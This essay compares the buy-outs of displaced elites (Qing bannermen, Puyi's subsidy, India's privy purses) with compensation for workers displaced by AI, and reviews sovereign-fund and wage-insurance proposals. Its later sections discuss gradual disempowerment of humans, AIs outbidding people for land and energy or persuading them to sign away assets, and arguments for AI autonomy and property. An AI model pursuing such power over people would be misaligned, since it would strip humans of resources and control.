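Some white farmers have meanwhile returned to the land as partners or tenants, without regaining ownership. The Zimbabwean reports that about 400 now farm in joint ventures with black landholders, and that another 400 never stopped farming but kept only part of their old farms. Those returning bring experience of commercial farming, which the government could not redistribute with the land titles. Some are the children of evicted owners, now in their thirties and forties, and a few work the same fields their parents did.

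## What happened to elites who kept a promised stipend instead?

China's last dynasty and India's princes both gave up power in return for an income that a new government promised to keep paying. Neither group received bonds. The Chinese republic paid the imperial court irregularly for about twelve years and then stopped. India paid its princes for almost twenty-two years, until Parliament amended the constitution to end the payments.

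### The exchange China considered

The Manchus, a people from the north-east, ruled China as the Qing dynasty from the seventeenth century until 1912. The dynasty's hereditary soldiers belonged to units called the Eight Banners. By the end of Qing rule, about 300,000 of them received stipends in silver and grain, which helped to support perhaps five or six million "banner people". In practice, banner people could not work in trade or most other occupations.

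In 1907 officials debated a settlement like the one Japan had made with its samurai. Duanfang, a Manchu governor-general, proposed giving soldiers in the provinces ten years' stipends and letting them go. Xiong Xiling, who had travelled with him to study foreign governments, calculated that doing this for every banner soldier would cost 100 million taels of silver (a tael was about 37 grams), which the state could not afford. He also rejected bonds because people trusted government debt so little that soldiers would be "exchanging a solid stipend for an empty certificate".

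In September 1907 the court ordered the provincial garrisons to settle a tenth of their soldiers on farms each year and stop their stipends. The historian Edward Rhoads shows in *Manchus and Han* that the plan was impractical from the start, because most garrisons had little usable land and no money to buy more. The garrison at Chengdu needed about 3,500 acres, which would have cost about 1.3 million taels. In January 1908 a rumour that stipends were about to end brought several hundred angry banner people to the commander's office, where they smashed an entrance and beat an officer.

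That December a new regent, Zaifeng, set up an office to reorganise the banners. Nine days later he assured the soldiers that their stipends would continue indefinitely. The dynasty fell just over three years later.

### Four million taels a year

The revolutionaries who rose in October 1911 wanted to avoid a long war, so they negotiated the abdication of the six-year-old emperor, Puyi. The terms appear in Exploring Chinese History's *The Articles of Favorable Treatment*. Puyi kept his title and private property, and could stay in the Forbidden City for the time being. The republic promised him four million taels a year and agreed to guard his family's tombs. In a separate agreement, it promised to continue the banner soldiers' stipends until it found a solution to their poverty.

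Under the articles, the subsidy would also change from four million taels to four million silver dollars once China had reformed its currency. In 1913 the government estimated the court's expenses for six months at $2,777,777, which matches two million taels at 0.72 taels to the dollar. At that rate, the change reduced the promised income by 28%.

The republic rarely paid on time or in full. Rhoads records payments of 150,000 taels in April 1912 and 600,000 that October, and thinks the government paid much of what it owed in the early years. One payment in November 1915 was $700,000, less than a fifth of that year's subsidy. When Puyi married in 1922, officials apologised for being unable to pay in full and sent $100,000. They called $20,000 of this a present and counted the other $80,000, or 2% of a year's subsidy, towards what the government owed.

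The court sold and pawned its art to cover its expenses. It had also lent the republic more than 70,000 palace treasures for a museum. In 1916 the government agreed to buy them when it had the money, and their value was later put at $3.5 million. Puyi's English tutor, Reginald Johnston, said the government never paid any of it, though he was not neutral.

Politics threatened the subsidy as much as lack of money did. In July 1917 a general named Zhang Xun put Puyi back on the throne for twelve days, and many republicans demanded an end to the payments. The government in Beijing blamed Zhang and kept the agreement. But in October 1924 Feng Yuxiang, one of the generals who had wanted to cancel it in 1917, took control of the capital. Two weeks later he gave Puyi three hours to leave the palace. He also cut the subsidy to $500,000 a year, but Puyi apparently never received any of it. The government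 then divided the court's possessions into private and public property and took the public part, including the palaces and much of the art, without compensation.

In 1931 China's new leader, Chiang Kai-shek, offered to resume a yearly subsidy if Puyi refused to work with the Japanese, who were occupying Manchuria. Puyi did not trust him, because Chiang's soldiers had looted two of the imperial tombs in 1928 and the government had punished nobody. This was another case of the commitment problem, since Chiang had no way to make his promise believable. Puyi became the head of Japan's puppet state instead.

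### How the soldiers' stipends ended

Most banner soldiers in the provinces lost their stipends much sooner than the court lost its subsidy. Payments stopped at once where the soldiers had resisted the revolution to the end, as in Xi'an and Nanjing. Elsewhere, they usually received help for a few months. The new authorities in Jingzhou promised six months of rations and delivered three, though they later added $20,000 in relief. The Guangzhou authorities agreed to pay $73,000 a month, but from April 1912 each person received only 80 cents a month, and those payments ended in the summer of 1913.

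Beijing's banner people did better, probably because the government could not ignore them. They still made up a fifth to a quarter of the city's population in the early 1920s. Their grain allowance ended around 1913–14, but the cash payments continued. In July 1918 one of the 24 banners had more than 8,400 people on its payroll. A private was due 2.1 taels a month, down from an official three before the late nineteenth-century cuts, and received it in dollars at a discount. By the early 1920s the government paid only at three festivals a year, usually little more than ten debased copper dollars each time. The last payments came in late 1924.

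The republic also failed to replace the stipends with work. In 1914 the cabinet proposed borrowing £5 million to move 800,000 people from Beijing to uncultivated land on the frontiers, using the $9 million a year it spent on stipends as security. An advisory council refused to add to the national debt without better figures on the people and the land. In Jingzhou, officials gave poor banner people $30 each and sent them to other parts of the province. Most had no trade, could not earn a living and came back.

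### What the banner people lived on

Many bannermen found work in the police. More than three quarters of Beijing's 10,000 policemen in the 1920s had banner status, according to a historian whom Rhoads cites. Others stayed in the army or became clerks at foreign legations, and so many pulled rickshaws that they dominated the trade. In Guangzhou, by one rough estimate, a fifth lived comfortably, three fifths got by as pedlars and labourers, and a fifth survived on odd jobs or begging. Some in the provinces starved or froze in the first winter after the revolution. Families in Manchuria had an easier time, because many already farmed, hunted or fished and had never depended entirely on stipends.

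Sidney Gamble, an American who surveyed Beijing in the late 1910s, thought that generations of government support had left many Manchus unfit for work, and that some would rather starve than take a job. Rhoads largely accepts this, but so many Manchus pulled rickshaws that the claim is hard to believe of the group as a whole. Manchus also faced discrimination. Employers often turned away anyone with a Manchu-sounding name, and one Beijing doctor got his medical licence only after taking a Han Chinese name in 1916.

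Many others hid their origins, so their families are hard to trace. In the 1953 census, fewer than 2.5 million people identified as Manchu, about half the estimated banner population before the revolution. Families who prospered under a Chinese name may be missing from accounts of Manchu poverty.

### India's privy purses

At independence in 1947, India contained more than 500 states whose princes had ruled under British supervision. The new government persuaded the princes to join their states to India and give up their powers and state revenues. In return, each received a privy purse, a yearly allowance for himself and his family.

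The usual formula for the purse gave the prince 10% of the state's revenue between 100,000 and 500,000 rupees and 7.5% of anything above that, with a higher rate on the first 100,000. A state with a revenue of five million rupees therefore paid its prince about 400,000, or 8%. The normal maximum was one million, but the largest states negotiated more. Hyderabad's ruler received 4,285,714 rupees, according to the web article *Privy Purse in India* (2018).

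The constitution of 1950 guaranteed the purses and exempted them from income tax. It also charged them directly to the central government's main account, so they did not need a yearly vote in Parliament. But it did not protect them against inflation. Consumer prices more than doubled between 1950 and 1970, so an unchanged purse bought less than half as much in 1970 as it had in 1950.

The government generally reduced a purse when an heir succeeded. It later set Hyderabad's at two million rupees. By 1970 that sum was worth about 900,000 in 1950 prices, roughly a fifth of the original purse.

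The tax exemption became more valuable over time. By 1971 India's top income tax rate was above 90%. A prince who paid 90% on his other income would have needed 1,000 rupees of taxable interest to replace 100 rupees of his purse.

### One vote short

Several princes campaigned against the ruling Congress party in the 1967 election, and that summer the party resolved to end their privileges. In May 1970 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government introduced a constitutional amendment to abolish the purses. It passed the lower house that September, but the upper house vote of 149 to 75 was one short of the required two-thirds majority.

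The government then tried to end the purses without a constitutional amendment. The president withdrew his recognition of the princes as rulers, which stopped the payments. Vajiram & Ravi's *Privy Purse, Meaning, History, Purpose, Abolishment, Cases* explains that the princes challenged the order in the Supreme Court and won because the government could not remove a constitutional guarantee by executive order.

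The victory lasted about a year. Gandhi won a large majority in the March 1971 election and introduced another amendment. She cited the goal of "an egalitarian social order" in the reasons printed with Parliament of India's *The Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (1971). In the upper house, a supporter of the bill conceded that many inequalities would remain but argued for removing them "step by step", according to the Rajya Sabha's record, *Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Bill, 1971* (1971).

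The amendment became law on 28 December 1971. It abolished the purses and cancelled every right and obligation connected with them (Constitution of India, *Article 363A*). The following August, the law minister introduced a bill to end the princes' remaining privileges. The bill included temporary provisions to help them adjust (Rajya Sabha, *The Rulers of Indian State (Abolition of Privileges) Bill, 1972*, 1972).

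### What the princes kept

The princes still had their private property, including palaces, land and jewels, although wealth taxes and limits on landholding reduced some of these fortunes. Some families had begun to earn money from their palaces well before 1971. The maharaja of Jaipur turned his Rambagh Palace into a hotel in 1957, and the Lake Palace in Udaipur became a hotel a few years later. In 1995 the Indian government bought the Hyderabad family's jewels from their trusts for about 2.2 billion rupees. After adjusting for the roughly eightfold rise in prices since 1970, that was more than 100 years of the two-million-rupee annual purse.

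Many Indian royal families also kept their local following and used it to win elections. Gayatri Devi, a maharani of Jaipur, entered Parliament in 1962. Members of the Scindia family of Gwalior have sat there for decades, and Amarinder Singh, from the Patiala royal family, twice became chief minister of Punjab. Their stipends may have helped pay for early campaigns, but these careers continued long after the stipends stopped.

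However, these are among the grandest families in India. Hundreds of princes had ruled much smaller states, and one received a purse of 192 rupees a year. Few of them had a palace suitable for a hotel. To find out how a typical princely family fared, researchers would need to use the full list of purses and trace the families who received small ones too.

### Would bonds have served them better?

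China and India are only two cases, and they differed in wealth, stability and much else, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of paying a stipend instead of a bond. But one can still ask what each government's bonds might have been worth.

Bonds might have failed in China too, as Xiong had feared. The republic's finances were so weak that in 1913 it took out a large foreign loan, partly to pay the court. The foreign lenders received interest until 1939, fifteen years after the court's subsidy ended, but they had a claim on China's salt tax, which foreign officials helped to collect. Banner soldiers would probably have received bonds with no such security, and the government had to restructure much of its domestic debt in 1921.

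Even a doubtful bond would have given soldiers the chance to sell early. Suppose a private with a stipend of 25 taels a year had received bonds with a face value of five years' stipend and sold them for 30% of that. He would have got about 38 taels, or eighteen months' stipend. This was more than most soldiers in the provincial garrisons received after the revolution, but much less than a soldier in Beijing collected over the next twelve years.

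India could easily afford the princes' purses, which by 1970 cost about 48 million rupees a year, roughly a thousandth of central government spending. The government chose to stop paying them but kept honouring its bonds. If the princes had received bonds in 1950 and sold some to banks and savers, cancelling those bonds in 1971 would have hurt many people besides the princes.

Whether the princes would have gained from such an exchange depends on the price. At an interest rate of 4%, twenty-two yearly payments of 100 rupees were worth about 1,450 rupees at the start, or 14.5 years' purchase. A prince who knew that the purses would end in 1971 should have refused any lower offer, even before considering tax. One who expected the purse to last forever should have refused anything below 25 years' purchase. Inflation would have eroded the value of the bonds as well.

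A bond would also have been harder to take away as punishment. Puyi's opponents wanted to stop his subsidy because of the 1917 restoration, and the princes' opposition to Congress gave the party a reason to end their purses. A prince who had sold his bonds could have campaigned against the government without putting that money at risk.

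## How far do displaced elites resemble people displaced by AI?

A prince whose allowance has stopped and a worker who has lost a job to a machine both have to live on assets, other work or whatever the state decides to pay. Some writers on AI go further and treat the old aristocracies as a model for humanity as a whole. The comparison works fairly well as a warning against relying on property, but less well as a forecast. Unlike the elites, workers are a majority, and AI may make compensation much easier to afford. But workers have no legal claim to their future wages, and full automation could close off the new careers that rescued many elite families.

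### What AI has done to jobs so far

AI has not caused mass unemployment, though young people may be finding it harder to enter the occupations most exposed to it. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employers adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing more of them.

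Critics doubt that AI is causing the gap. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening well after rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. But they accept that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before AI was in wide use, and that national surveys show smaller gaps.

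Other studies find weaker effects or none. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds that the unemployment rate of recent American graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) finds that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. But fewer people are leaving their jobs too, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

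These findings can all be true. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and works in a restaurant instead lowers employment in programming but is not unemployed.

### Humanity as an aristocracy

The comparison with aristocrats concerns a later stage, when AI can do nearly all work and people live on income from their assets. The computer scientist David Duvenaud made the comparison in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth. If owning nearly all the capital at the start did not keep landowners on top, it may not keep humans on top either.

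Writers who use this analogy give several reasons for the landowners' decline. Factories and railways were a new kind of capital, and knowing about farmland did little to help landowners choose between them. Many successful firms started small and grew on their own profits, so outsiders had few chances to buy in. The people who ran a business also knew far more about it than its shareholders. In an economy run by AI, the owners might not understand their companies at all.

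Newcomers can overtake the old owners without taking anything from them. Suppose humans own all the world's wealth, which then doubles ten times. At each doubling, they keep half of the gain on their capital and the rest goes to newcomers, who might be AI systems that own property. Total wealth is now 1,024 times as large. The original owners are about 58 times as rich (1.5¹⁰), but they own less than 6% of the total.

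People who are 58 times as rich can buy far more of anything that machines can make. But if the price of land rose as fast as total wealth, the original owners' fortune would buy less than 6% as much land as at the start. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Duvenaud co-wrote, similarly distinguishes "relative disempowerment", in which people stay well off but lose their influence over the economy, from "absolute disempowerment", in which they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

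The record of displaced elites supports only part of the analogy. The duke of Leinster's trustees missed industrial growth because they had lent 91% of his fund as mortgages. But Japan's former lords moved their wealth into banking and railways and stayed rich. Old owners can evidently move into a new economy when the people building it need their money.

Some writers expect owners of capital to keep their position rather than decline as the aristocrats did. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of a static society with "a locked-in ruling caste". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do all the work people do.) For most people the two forecasts differ less than they seem to, because most people own little capital. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that people with few savings when AGI arrives would be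 unable to support themselves afterwards. These people would resemble the poorer samurai more than the lords.

### Do institutions look after people they don't need?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on people. States need taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials, which encouraged them to build schools and extend political rights. If AI did the work and generated the tax revenue, governments would have less reason to do either. They compare this with states that live on oil income, which can be less responsive to their citizens. Police and soldiers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, a risk that a government with automated forces would not face.

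Paying people an income might not solve the problem, because a government that supports everyone has economic leverage over them, whereas one that lives on their taxes has to keep them productive. Duvenaud adds that people who depend on a universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, would compete for shares of it. If the total is fixed, one group can get more only if another gets less, though he accepts that people could also campaign together for a larger total.

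Meiji Japan fits this theory well. Soon after the government had conscripts, it stopped paying samurai. But conscription also made the state depend on commoners, whose sons it needed to train. If AI replaced both samurai and conscripts, the state would depend on machines and on whoever controlled them.

India fits less well, because its government paid the princes for almost twenty-two years even though they were of little use to it once they had handed over their states. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, though it still needs its people to work. Laws and habits can protect people for decades after the original reason for the protection has gone. The princes' experience suggests that it is weakest when the recipients become a political nuisance.

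### Is losing power so bad?

Aristocrats lost power relative to everyone else, but this did not necessarily make them worse off. Many stayed rich, and some became industrialists. Most other people gained a great deal from industry and from having a say in government, and few would want the old order back. Most people in history have had almost no influence over their rulers, and many still lived good lives. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses the aristocracy analogy to describe a peaceful future in which humans and AIs share power and both benefit. On this view, trying to keep humans in charge for ever would be like landowners trying to stop the Industrial Revolution.

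This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a smaller share of the world's wealth is a disaster in itself. Duvenaud thinks English aristocrats ended up slightly poorer even in absolute terms, but he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" in which humans fail to keep some small income forever.

The people who gained from the aristocrats' decline were human. AIs' gains from a human decline would make up for human losses only if AIs have lives that can go well or badly, which nobody has established. It is also easy to overestimate how many of the old elite stayed comfortable, because a duke who kept his castle is much easier to find than the grandson of a minor retainer. In Japan, most of the old warrior class had to find work.

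### Could property rights outlast usefulness?

Humanity could retire comfortably only if AIs, or the people who control them, respected the property of people who no longer produce anything. Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI labs, argues in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) that they would have good reason to do so. He asks why the other 49 states do not seize everything in Alaska, which is worth about $1 trillion, when they could change the constitution and would easily win a war. His main answer is that every other owner would fear being next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing.

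Assadi's historical example is Soviet Russia, which nationalised industry and requisitioned peasants' crops between 1918 and 1921. He says in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Expropriation cannot explain the whole collapse, because Russia was also fighting a civil war, but the Soviet government soon allowed some private trade again.

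Assadi wants to give AIs the right to earn wages and own property, so that they too would have something to lose if property became insecure. Humans could still own land and companies, but they could not own the AIs.

Filan objects that AIs could take property only from those who produce nothing, so an AI that still did useful work would have no reason to feel threatened. Assadi replies that each AI can expect newer ones to make it obsolete, and will then want to keep its savings. A rule that let others rob the unproductive would eventually apply to that AI too. Pensioners are a similar case, since the workers who pay for them expect to grow old, but Assadi does not rely on this example because people have special norms about the elderly.

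His argument requires many AIs of differing ability, none of which can seize everything alone or coordinate perfectly with the others. He accepts that it could fail if a far more powerful society of AIs suddenly confronted humans. The closest precedent he gives for this is the British colonisation of Tasmania, where the colonists shared no legal system with the weaker side and destroyed it.

*On owning galaxies* rejects the idea more completely. It argues that property depends on power, and that the Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they could. AIs might respect one another's property but not humans', or persuade people to sign away their assets legally. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* makes the more modest point that anyone who assumes stable property rights is already making assumptions about who governs and who holds power.

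The history of buy-outs supports the objectors on one important point, which is that governments have often taken property from one group without frightening everyone else. In Japan's land reform, many landlords lost more than 90% of the value of the payment for their land, yet Japanese business invested heavily in the decades that followed. India cancelled the princes' purses and went on honouring its bonds. In each case, other owners could see that they did not belong to the group the government had singled out, and humans who no longer work could be singled out in the same way.

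Assadi's argument is stronger against seizures with no clear limit, like those in Russia. Zimbabwe also lends it some support, since it is paying evicted farmers partly because it wants to borrow abroad again. But even there, foreigners with treaty protection have done much better than local farmers. People could therefore keep some property and still lose most of its value without a general collapse of property rights.

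### What workers have that elites lacked

Samurai and princes were small minorities, so a government could end their incomes without offending most of the country. Wage earners and their families are a majority in most democracies, so a party that left them without an income would find it hard to win an election. Votes helped even Japan's former landlords, a much smaller group, win a further payment in 1965. But wage earners' votes protect them only as long as elections decide policy, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that elections will continue to do so.

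Buying out a large number of people is also expensive. Labour earns about 60% of American national output. At 14 times annual income, the best rate for samurai, buying out all wages would cost 8.4 years of national output. Even at five times annual income, it would cost three years of output. Ending the stipends cost Japan about half a year's national income.

However, AI could also produce the money for compensation, whereas land reforms mostly moved existing income from one group to another. If AI doubled output, replacing every wage at its old level would take 30% of the new total. If output grew tenfold, it would take only 6%. The difficulty would then be getting the owners of AI to hand over the money.

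Workers may also receive more sympathy at first, because they earned their wages, whereas samurai and landlords lived on the work of others. That could change once workers live on payments too. Abei Iwane, the samurai who fought to give up his stipend, thought that anyone with an unearned income was robbing someone who worked. People may resent unearned income less if machines do the work.

### What elites had that workers lack

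The old elites had an income that the law recognised and officials could price. A samurai's stipend was in the records, and a landlord could show his rent roll. A worker usually has a contract that the employer can end, and no title to next year's wages, so his loss is harder to value. It is harder still for young people, because recent evidence suggests that employers have adjusted to AI mainly by hiring fewer of them. A 22-year-old whom nobody hires has not lost a job, and nobody can say for certain which job AI kept her from getting.

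British emancipation shows how much a recognised claim can matter. Parliament paid the slaveowners, who had one, and gave the freed people nothing.

Displaced elites could also start again. Samurai used their education to find work in a growing state and economy, and many slaveholders' sons in the American South recovered through trade, marriage and land. Displaced workers can do something similar as long as AI leaves enough other jobs. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of young people has fallen in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in jobs that depend on skills learned through practice. Formal schooling, which helped the sons of samurai rise, may therefore be less reliable for the children of today's workers.

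Full automation would not necessarily reduce wages to zero. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work but computing power remains scarce. In the long run, a worker can earn at most

wage = computing power needed to do the job × price of computing power.

If AI needs 1,000 units of computing power at £50 each to do a job, the job can pay a person up to £50,000. Restrepo concludes that average wages would be higher than before AGI but would stop growing with the economy. If workers earn £60 of £100 in output, and wages stay at £60 while output rises to £1,000, labour's share falls from 60% to 6%. A worker who owns no shares would be no poorer than before, but would get nothing from the growth.

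*Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* is less optimistic about the wage itself. If a better program could do the same job with one unit of computing power, the job could pay a human at most £50. At that wage, an employer might decide that managing a human isn't worth the trouble. Both accounts tie wages to the cost of a machine substitute, so they differ mainly in how low they expect that cost to fall. Workers would have a second career in Restrepo's economy, but they might not have one in the economy this paper describes.

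Finally, the old elites often helped write the terms of their own buyouts. Slaveowners sat in Parliament, Russian nobles helped draft the emancipation law, and former samurai ran the government that ended the stipends. Workers facing replacement by AI can vote, but companies that profit from replacing them can spend some of that profit on lobbying. Workers can also strike, though a strike loses its force once a machine can do the job.

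This gives workers a reason to seek a settlement early, while employers still need most of them and governments still depend on their taxes. Other voters will be hard to persuade while the clearest signs of harm are confined to people in their early twenties.

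## Which compensation schemes for displaced workers would hold their value?

A bond large enough to replace a wage today could leave its owner far behind everyone else within 20 years if AI made the economy grow quickly. Shares in a broad fund would have a better chance of keeping up, but they would pay less at first and might crash. Few current proposals would buy out wages, and most would instead pay something to everyone or help people for a limited time after they lose a job.

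### Who controls the capital?

Trammell and Ho sort proposals for sharing income after AGI by how much control they give people over capital, meaning the machines and companies that would then earn most of the income. Charity gives the least, because it depends on the owners' goodwill. A universal basic income (UBI) gives a little more, since people receive cash from the state and can vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state also votes as a shareholder and can collect dividends from a company that has moved abroad. Under universal basic capital (UBC), people own shares themselves, so they receive the dividends and vote as shareholders.

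The strongest version adds "kill switches", devices that would let each citizen redirect, shut down or even destroy a particular piece of equipment. Trammell and Ho compare this to workers withholding their labour in a strike. They accept that it could be very dangerous and use it mainly to illustrate the principle. But a strike works because many people stop at once. A citizen who switched off one machine would mainly lose her own income, so citizens would need something like a union to act together.

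The order is not strict. A sovereign wealth fund with a large block of votes might influence a company more than millions of small shareholders could, and a government might hand out shares that carry no votes.

### Why not just give people cash?

People who want the security of owning capital could buy it with their basic income. Trammell and Ho therefore compare UBC to food stamps, which also give people a particular good instead of letting them choose. They offer three reasons why the state might give people capital instead of income. People used to living on wages might save too little. If a few people owned most of the capital, they might gain too much political power, which would harm everyone else. And a large fund can invest more cheaply than an individual, or buy into private companies that are not open to small investors.

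Cash lets people decide what they need most. It may also be safer than critics of universal basic income fear, because rich countries already support many people whose labour earns little, especially the elderly.

The history of buy-outs supports the worry about concentrated ownership more than the worry about saving. Many of Taiwan's landlords reportedly sold their company shares early and cheaply, so handing out shares may not spread ownership for long. But many samurai sold their bonds because they could not live on the interest, not only through poor judgement, and a ban on selling would have left them without enough to eat. Capital can therefore replace cash only if it provides enough income to live on.

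### What governments and AI companies propose

The largest American proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill he published in June 2026. It would require each company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales to issue new shares to a federal fund until the fund owned half of the company. Sanders's office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*), and Broadband Breakfast reports that every American would at first receive $1,000. The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call (2026).

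Under the bill, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year, about $350 billion, without the fund having to sell shares. The source of that cash is unclear, because fast-growing technology companies often pay little or no dividend. The fund's representatives on company boards could also put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit, which might be good policy but could reduce the payments.

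President Trump also wants AI companies to give the public a stake, and the stakes under discussion range from 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). At Sanders's valuation and payout rate, a 5% stake in the same companies would pay each American about $100 a year. Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026) lists taxes on the industry and federal funding in return for shares among the possible ways to get one.

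Trump's officials disagreed about who should hold the shares. *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. In Trammell and Ho's terms, Bessent's idea is closer to UBC.

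In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns to citizens. Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the company did not specify who would provide the money. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has elsewhere suggested taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If companies paid by issuing new shares, the fund would own about 39% of each company after 20 years. By July he was suggesting that leading AI companies each give the US government 5%, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

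Anthropic (2026) would extend the government's accounts to young adults and to workers in the most exposed occupations, and eventually to all working-age adults. The accounts can hold only index funds, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting them hold other assets too. The company concedes that such accounts grow too slowly to compensate people who lose their jobs soon. A $1,000 deposit that earned 5% a year after inflation would be worth only $1,276 after five years. For large and lasting job losses, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests in the same paper a basic income paid for by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains. Anthropic would presumably find most of these ideas cheaper than giving up half its shares.

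In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). The minister Jason Stockwood has suggested "some sort of UBI" alongside retraining (Fortune, 2026).

### Help for people who lose their jobs

None of these funds could pay out much in time to help a worker who loses her job next year. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If her pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 and the insurance covered half the loss, she would receive $10,000 a year, usually for a limited time. Anthropic cites American evidence that such schemes pay for themselves, because people return to work sooner, draw less unemployment benefit and pay more tax, but adds that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

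Wage insurance does nothing for someone who cannot find another job, so Third Way, an American think tank, wants to combine it with stronger unemployment insurance. The economist Ioana Marinescu goes further in *Resilient by Design*, proposing longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI, and an income guarantee if joblessness becomes widespread and lasting. One advantage is that nobody needs to predict how severe the disruption will be. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, who study how AI could affect the federal budget, also favour policies that would work in several different futures.

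The hardest problem is proving that AI caused a particular loss. The Progressive Policy Institute is using a grant, described in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), to design "livelihood insurance" that would pay out after broad changes in an occupation. Workers would not have to show why they were dismissed. Depending on its rules, the scheme might also cover a 22-year-old whom nobody had hired. But it would also pay people whose occupation had shrunk for reasons other than AI, and the institute has not yet reported how it would set the trigger for payments.

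These payments don't last long enough for inflation to erode them much. The greater danger is that they run out before the worker finds a new job, or that her old occupation never recovers.

### A wage exchanged for bonds or shares

Japan gave its poorest samurai 7% bonds worth 14 times their annual stipend. No major proposal offers displaced workers those terms. Under them, a worker who earned $60,000 a year would receive $840,000 in bonds, which would pay $58,800 a year in interest, or 98% of the wage. After 20 years of 3% inflation, that interest would buy about 54% of what the wage originally bought.

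Suppose AI also makes average real income grow by 10% a year, far faster than rich countries grow today. After 20 years, average income would be 6.7 times as high, and the bondholder's income relative to the average would be about 8% of what it was.

The alternative is $840,000 in a broad fund of company shares. In this example, the fund pays out 3% of its value each year. After these payments, its value grows in real terms by either 10% a year, as fast as average income, or only 2%. Growth could be this slow if most new profits went to private companies or newcomers that the fund did not own. The table also shows what happens if share prices halve in the twentieth year.

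| $840,000 held in | First year's income | Income after 20 years, in today's money | Share of old relative position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% bonds | $58,800 | $32,600 | 8% |
| 4% bonds indexed to prices | $33,600 | $33,600 | 8% |
| Fund that grows 10% a year | $25,200 | $169,500 | 42% |
| The same fund after a crash | $25,200 | $84,800 | 21% |
| Fund that grows 2% a year | $25,200 | $37,400 | 9% |
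| The same fund after a crash | $25,200 | $18,700 | 5% |

The indexed bond pays 4% because that is roughly what a 7% bond earns after 3% inflation. Its owner receives less income at the start, and her principal keeps its purchasing power, but she falls just as far behind the average. Only the fast-growing fund comes close to keeping up, and it starts at only 42% of the wage.

That low starting income is a serious problem for someone with no other earnings. If she kept spending $58,800 a year in today's money and the fund earned 5% after inflation, she would have to sell shares every year and would run out of money in about 26 years. If share prices halved immediately after the buyout, she would run out in about nine. A crash in the first year would hurt her much more than one in the twentieth.

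### What it would cost to buy out everyone

American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to the British magazine Prospect. Buying out those wages at 14 times their annual value would cost $168 trillion, or nearly six years of national output. (The earlier figure of 8.4 years is higher because it counts labour's full share of output, which also includes benefits paid by employers and the earnings of the self-employed.) The bonds would pay $11.8 trillion a year in interest, more than twice the federal government's total revenue in 2024.

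Even much smaller payments are expensive. A 2019 paper co-written by the economist Jesse Rothstein found that paying every American adult $12,000 a year would require nearly doubling federal tax revenue, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*. The $350 billion a year from Sanders's fund would replace about 3% of wages.

A majority also cannot pay for its own buyout. Suppose 20 workers each earn $60,000. If the government buys out one of them for $58,800 a year, the other 19 can cover it for about $3,100 each. If it buys out ten, the other ten must each pay $58,800, almost their whole wage. If it buys out all 20 and taxes only them, each pays the full $58,800 back in tax. Japan could pension off its samurai because everyone else greatly outnumbered them.

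The money for a general buyout would have to come from people who gain when machines replace workers. If output stayed the same and employers kept the $12 trillion they had paid in wages, it would become profit, and a tax on it could just cover the interest. But competition between AI companies might lower prices instead. Workers would then gain as consumers, while a tax on AI companies' profits would raise much less than expected.

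### Six points on which the schemes differ

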